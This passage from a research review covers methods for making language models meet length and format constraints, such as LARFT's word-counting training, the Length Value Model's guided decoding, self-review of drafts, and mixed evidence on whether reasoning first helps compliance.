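Other work suggests how much an automatic score can overstate a system's compliance. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to simplify Russian for language learners. According to an automatic scorer, 87% of its texts were at the requested level. In a manual assessment, 75% matched the level's grammar. The two checks measure somewhat different things, so the gap is only a rough guide to the overstatement. In *Text Adaptation to Plain Language and Easy Read via Automatic Post-Editing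 Cycles* (2025), another editing loop raised readability scores, but the texts became less similar in meaning to their sources, slightly for plain language and more so for Easy Read, a more heavily simplified format.

### Training a model to count its own words

*LARFT* (March 2026) argues that models miss requested lengths partly because they misjudge how much they have written. Its researchers trained four models with three to eight billion parameters on 8,732 requests for texts of 10 to 4,000 words. The model wrote four answers to each request, and a program gave each answer a reward:

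reward = 1 − |length − target| / target, with a minimum of 0

For a 60-word target, a 50-word text would get 0.83. Training then made answers like the better ones in each group more likely.

*LARFT* adds a second task to ordinary reinforcement learning. The model is shown its own text again, says how many words it contains, and learns the correct count. Even text of the wrong length is useful for this task, because a program can always count its words. The counting task matters most at the start of training and fades out by the end.

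The table shows scores out of 100 on LIFEBench, only for length targets under 4,000 words. The last column gives the average length deviation before and after training, ignoring its direction.

| Model | Untrained | Length reward only | *LARFT* | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 39% to 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 70.9 | 80.6 | 31% to 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.9 | 64.0 | 69.8 | 45% to 18% |
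| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 67.4 | 77.5 | 41% to 13% |

About two-thirds of the average gain came from training with the length reward alone. Training only on counting barely changed the scores, with Qwen2.5-3B rising from 46.0 to 46.8 and Llama-3.2-3B falling from 40.9 to 40.7. But the length reward helped models more if they had first been trained to count. Counting training therefore seems to help only if the model also practises writing to a target length.

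Another possible explanation is that the counting task helped by keeping the models' outputs varied. With the length reward alone, outputs quickly became less varied during training, which can stop a model from finding better answers. An unrelated side task might therefore have helped too.

The researchers also predicted the length of the finished text from the model's internal state at the first token, and this worked best after *LARFT* training. But the request states the target, so once a model hits its targets, any method that can detect the target in the internal state will also predict the length. Xiao and colleagues found that models' estimates of their own output length got worse as texts got longer, which offers some independent support. However, they measured the error in words, so a model that was always 10% off would show the same pattern.

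A quality score for long texts rose for three of the models and fell by half a point for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper says no model lost more than 2.0 points on three tests of general ability, but in its results Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82.5% to 74.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on one constraint can also make a model worse at following others. The same model's IFEval score fell from 85.9% to 81.4%, and to 73.4% with the length reward alone.

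### Predicting how much text is left

*Length Value Model* (April 2026) leaves the writing model unchanged and adds a second model that estimates, after each token, how much text is still to come. Its training data needs no human labels, because a program can count the remaining tokens at any point in a finished text. The second model predicts this value:

value = −(1 − γ^(remaining tokens))

Here γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, the value is −0.39 with 50 tokens left and −0.01 with one left. The formula puts every length between −1 and 0, which makes lengths from a few tokens to over 32,000 easier to learn.

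To reach an exact length, the writing model proposes several next tokens. The second model estimates how many tokens would follow each one, and a program picks the token whose estimate is closest to the number left before the target. With ten tokens left, for example, the program would tend to avoid "because" if that word usually leads to a long clause.

The researchers tested this on a version of LIFEBench with targets of 32 to 1,024 tokens. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

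| Method | Passes | Score | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 30.9 | 71% |
| Best of eight attempts | 8 | 58.1 | 29% |
| *Length Value Model* | 1 | 64.8 | 44% |
| Repeated revision | 8 | 71.3 | 14% |
| Repeated revision with *Length Value Model* | 8 | 83.6 | 6% |

The single guided text scored higher than the best of eight ordinary ones, although its average deviation from the target was larger. A few texts that ran far over the target could explain this, because they would raise the average deviation but could not score below zero. The gains may also be smaller for a 60-word summary, because the small model in Retkowski and Waibel's study was already much better at word targets than at token targets.

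The evidence on quality comes from mathematics, where the researchers used a gentler version of the method to steer Qwen2.5-3B towards shorter answers. At about 200 tokens, the model solved 63% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 6% when a program cut answers off at a limit. Cutting answers off is a weak baseline, but the method also did better than stating the limit in the prompt.

Exact control is riskier for quality because the program chooses among the proposed tokens by length alone. Increasing the number of proposed tokens from one to 128 raised the score from 29.3 to 72.1, but a longer list also includes less suitable words. Guided writing took 1.9 times as long as ordinary writing.

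### Can a model check its own draft?

For constraints on content, which code can't check, the option that needs the fewest resources is to have the same model review its own draft. Park (2025), in *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, tested this with Llama-3.3-70B. A stronger model first lists the task and constraints in the request. Llama then writes a draft, checks it for faults such as repetition, assesses each constraint separately and revises only the parts that need it. Park stopped after three rounds because further rounds brought little improvement.

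Park had a program supply the length, so this isn't pure self-review. By the model's own assessment, 11,686 of 30,000 first drafts (39%) scored higher after revision. The other 61% weren't necessarily failed revisions, since some of those drafts may have had nothing to fix.

Park then trained Llama to prefer the successful revisions over the first drafts. Llama's strict all-pass rate rose from 61.7% to 64.3% on IFEval and from 25.0% to 35.0% on Multi-IF, which uses multi-turn conversations in several languages. Training on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same results. GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, preferred the revision over the first draft 64% of the time, but the comparison included only drafts where revision had improved compliance.

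The starting score of 61.7% is suspiciously low, since Dong and colleagues measured the same model at 92.1% on IFEval's prompts. Park limited drafts to 500 tokens and used settings that discourage repeated words. If Park also used these settings in the test, the model would have had more difficulty reaching minimum lengths and repeating keywords. A gain of less than three points from such a low start is weak evidence that self-review would help a model running normally.

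The details of the review mattered a great deal. Without examples, scoring guidelines or the check for structural faults, the IFEval score was 61.4%, no better than without training. When the model reviewed all the constraints at once, only 53% of its reviews produced a usable score, compared with 97% when it reviewed them separately.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that self-review worked best on answers that were easy to check. On logic puzzles in which a model has to find true and false values that satisfy every condition, self-review raised the share Claude Haiku 4.5 solved from 75.6% to 93.6%. Across five models, review turned a correct answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of the puzzles. On harder reasoning and knowledge questions, this happened in up to 13% of cases. The study did not include summaries, but checking that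 a summary has three sentences is more like checking a puzzle than judging whether it omits an important objection is.

Self-review also gives the model no new information. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) concludes that when a model revises without it, the process is like writing the answer again. This fits the modest gains from self-correction in Vasileva's test with many constraints, and it is a reason to give the model new information, such as a word count or an outside reader's comments.

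### Does it help to reason first?

Studies disagree about whether models comply better when they write out their reasoning before they answer.

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) told 14 models to reason step by step. Thirteen then did worse on IFEval, and all 14 did worse on ComplexBench, a test with linked constraints. The share of IFEval constraints that Llama-3-8B met fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. The differences were much smaller for models with built-in reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without reasoning and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3.

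Li and colleagues attribute the losses to reduced attention to the constraints. When a model reasoned first, it usually gave less attention to the words stating the constraints while writing its answer. Some of this drop is automatic, because attention weights add up to one and reasoning spreads them over many more words. In the small model they analysed in detail, attention fell further in cases where reasoning had hurt compliance, which is better evidence for their explanation.

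*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) also found that compliance fell when the researchers forced models to reason for longer. Training with longer responses made models better at mathematics but reduced compliance. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found no general trend, although compliance fell slightly for Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. It used only 57 prompts.

However, *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training for deeper reasoning improved compliance with complex instructions. It argues that much reasoning is superficial because the model just restates the instructions. *ImpRIF* (2026) found gains from rewarding the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer. In ManyIFEval, o3-mini met all ten instructions much more often at high reasoning effort than at low.

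Results for exact lengths were mixed even within one test. On the token targets in *Length Value Model*, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 35.5 to 53.2, but its average deviation also rose, from 66% to 87%.

Part of the disagreement may come from the mix of constraints in each test. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran five Qwen3 models on IFEval with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning lowered the all-pass rate by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but it changed the result on 10% to 20% of prompts. For Qwen3-8B, 5.2% of prompts went from fail to pass and 6.5% from pass to fail.

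Senthil Kumar then sorted the constraints into three groups and tested the same groups on four Hunyuan models. The table shows how compliance changed, in percentage points, when the models used reasoning. The third column includes only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 20%.

| Constraints | Qwen3 | Qwen3, similar lengths | Hunyuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, such as word limits and letter counts | +5.3 | +3.6 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
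| Exact form, such as no commas or a fixed closing phrase | −8.5 | −1.8 | −5.3 to −9.6 |
| Others, such as forbidden words and sentence counts | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

Senthil Kumar put constraints in the "exact form" group because reasoning had reduced compliance with them, so the Qwen3 figures partly reflect that choice. The Hunyuan results are better evidence because the groups were already fixed. Reasoning reduced exact-form compliance in all four Hunyuan models, but it raised the overall score for three and left the fourth unchanged. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions just because they used different models or a different mix of constraints.

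Much of the loss on exact form seems to come from changes in answer length. Longer answers have more places for a stray comma, and the loss was much smaller among answers of similar length. But that comparison leaves out the cases where reasoning changed the length most, so it can't show exactly how much length contributed.

The grouping doesn't explain every disagreement. Li and colleagues report that reasoning made models better at putting quotation marks around a response and worse at keeping to word limits. Senthil Kumar found the reverse for both. Whether a model has learned to use its reasoning probably matters too. A model that drafts a summary and counts the words should gain more than one that only repeats "under 60 words" in its reasoning.

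Studies also disagree about how reasoning affects the content of summaries. *Reasoning or Not?* (2025) describes a case in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning led to a wordier dialogue summary with a possible factual error. But *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) found that reasoning models wrote more complete and more concise summaries than comparable models without reasoning, though the summaries were no more faithful and sometimes less so. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) found that reasoning helped only in some set-ups, although GPT-5, which reasons internally, gave the most faithful summaries. All three studies concern general summaries, not compliance with a user's constraints.

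If reasoning helps with some requests and hurts with others, a system could use it selectively. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model to predict when reasoning would help. On IFEval, this recovered much of the loss caused by reasoning, and Llama-3-8B rose from 59.0% to 69.7%. But ten of the 13 models in their results table, including Llama-3-8B, still scored lower than they did without reasoning.
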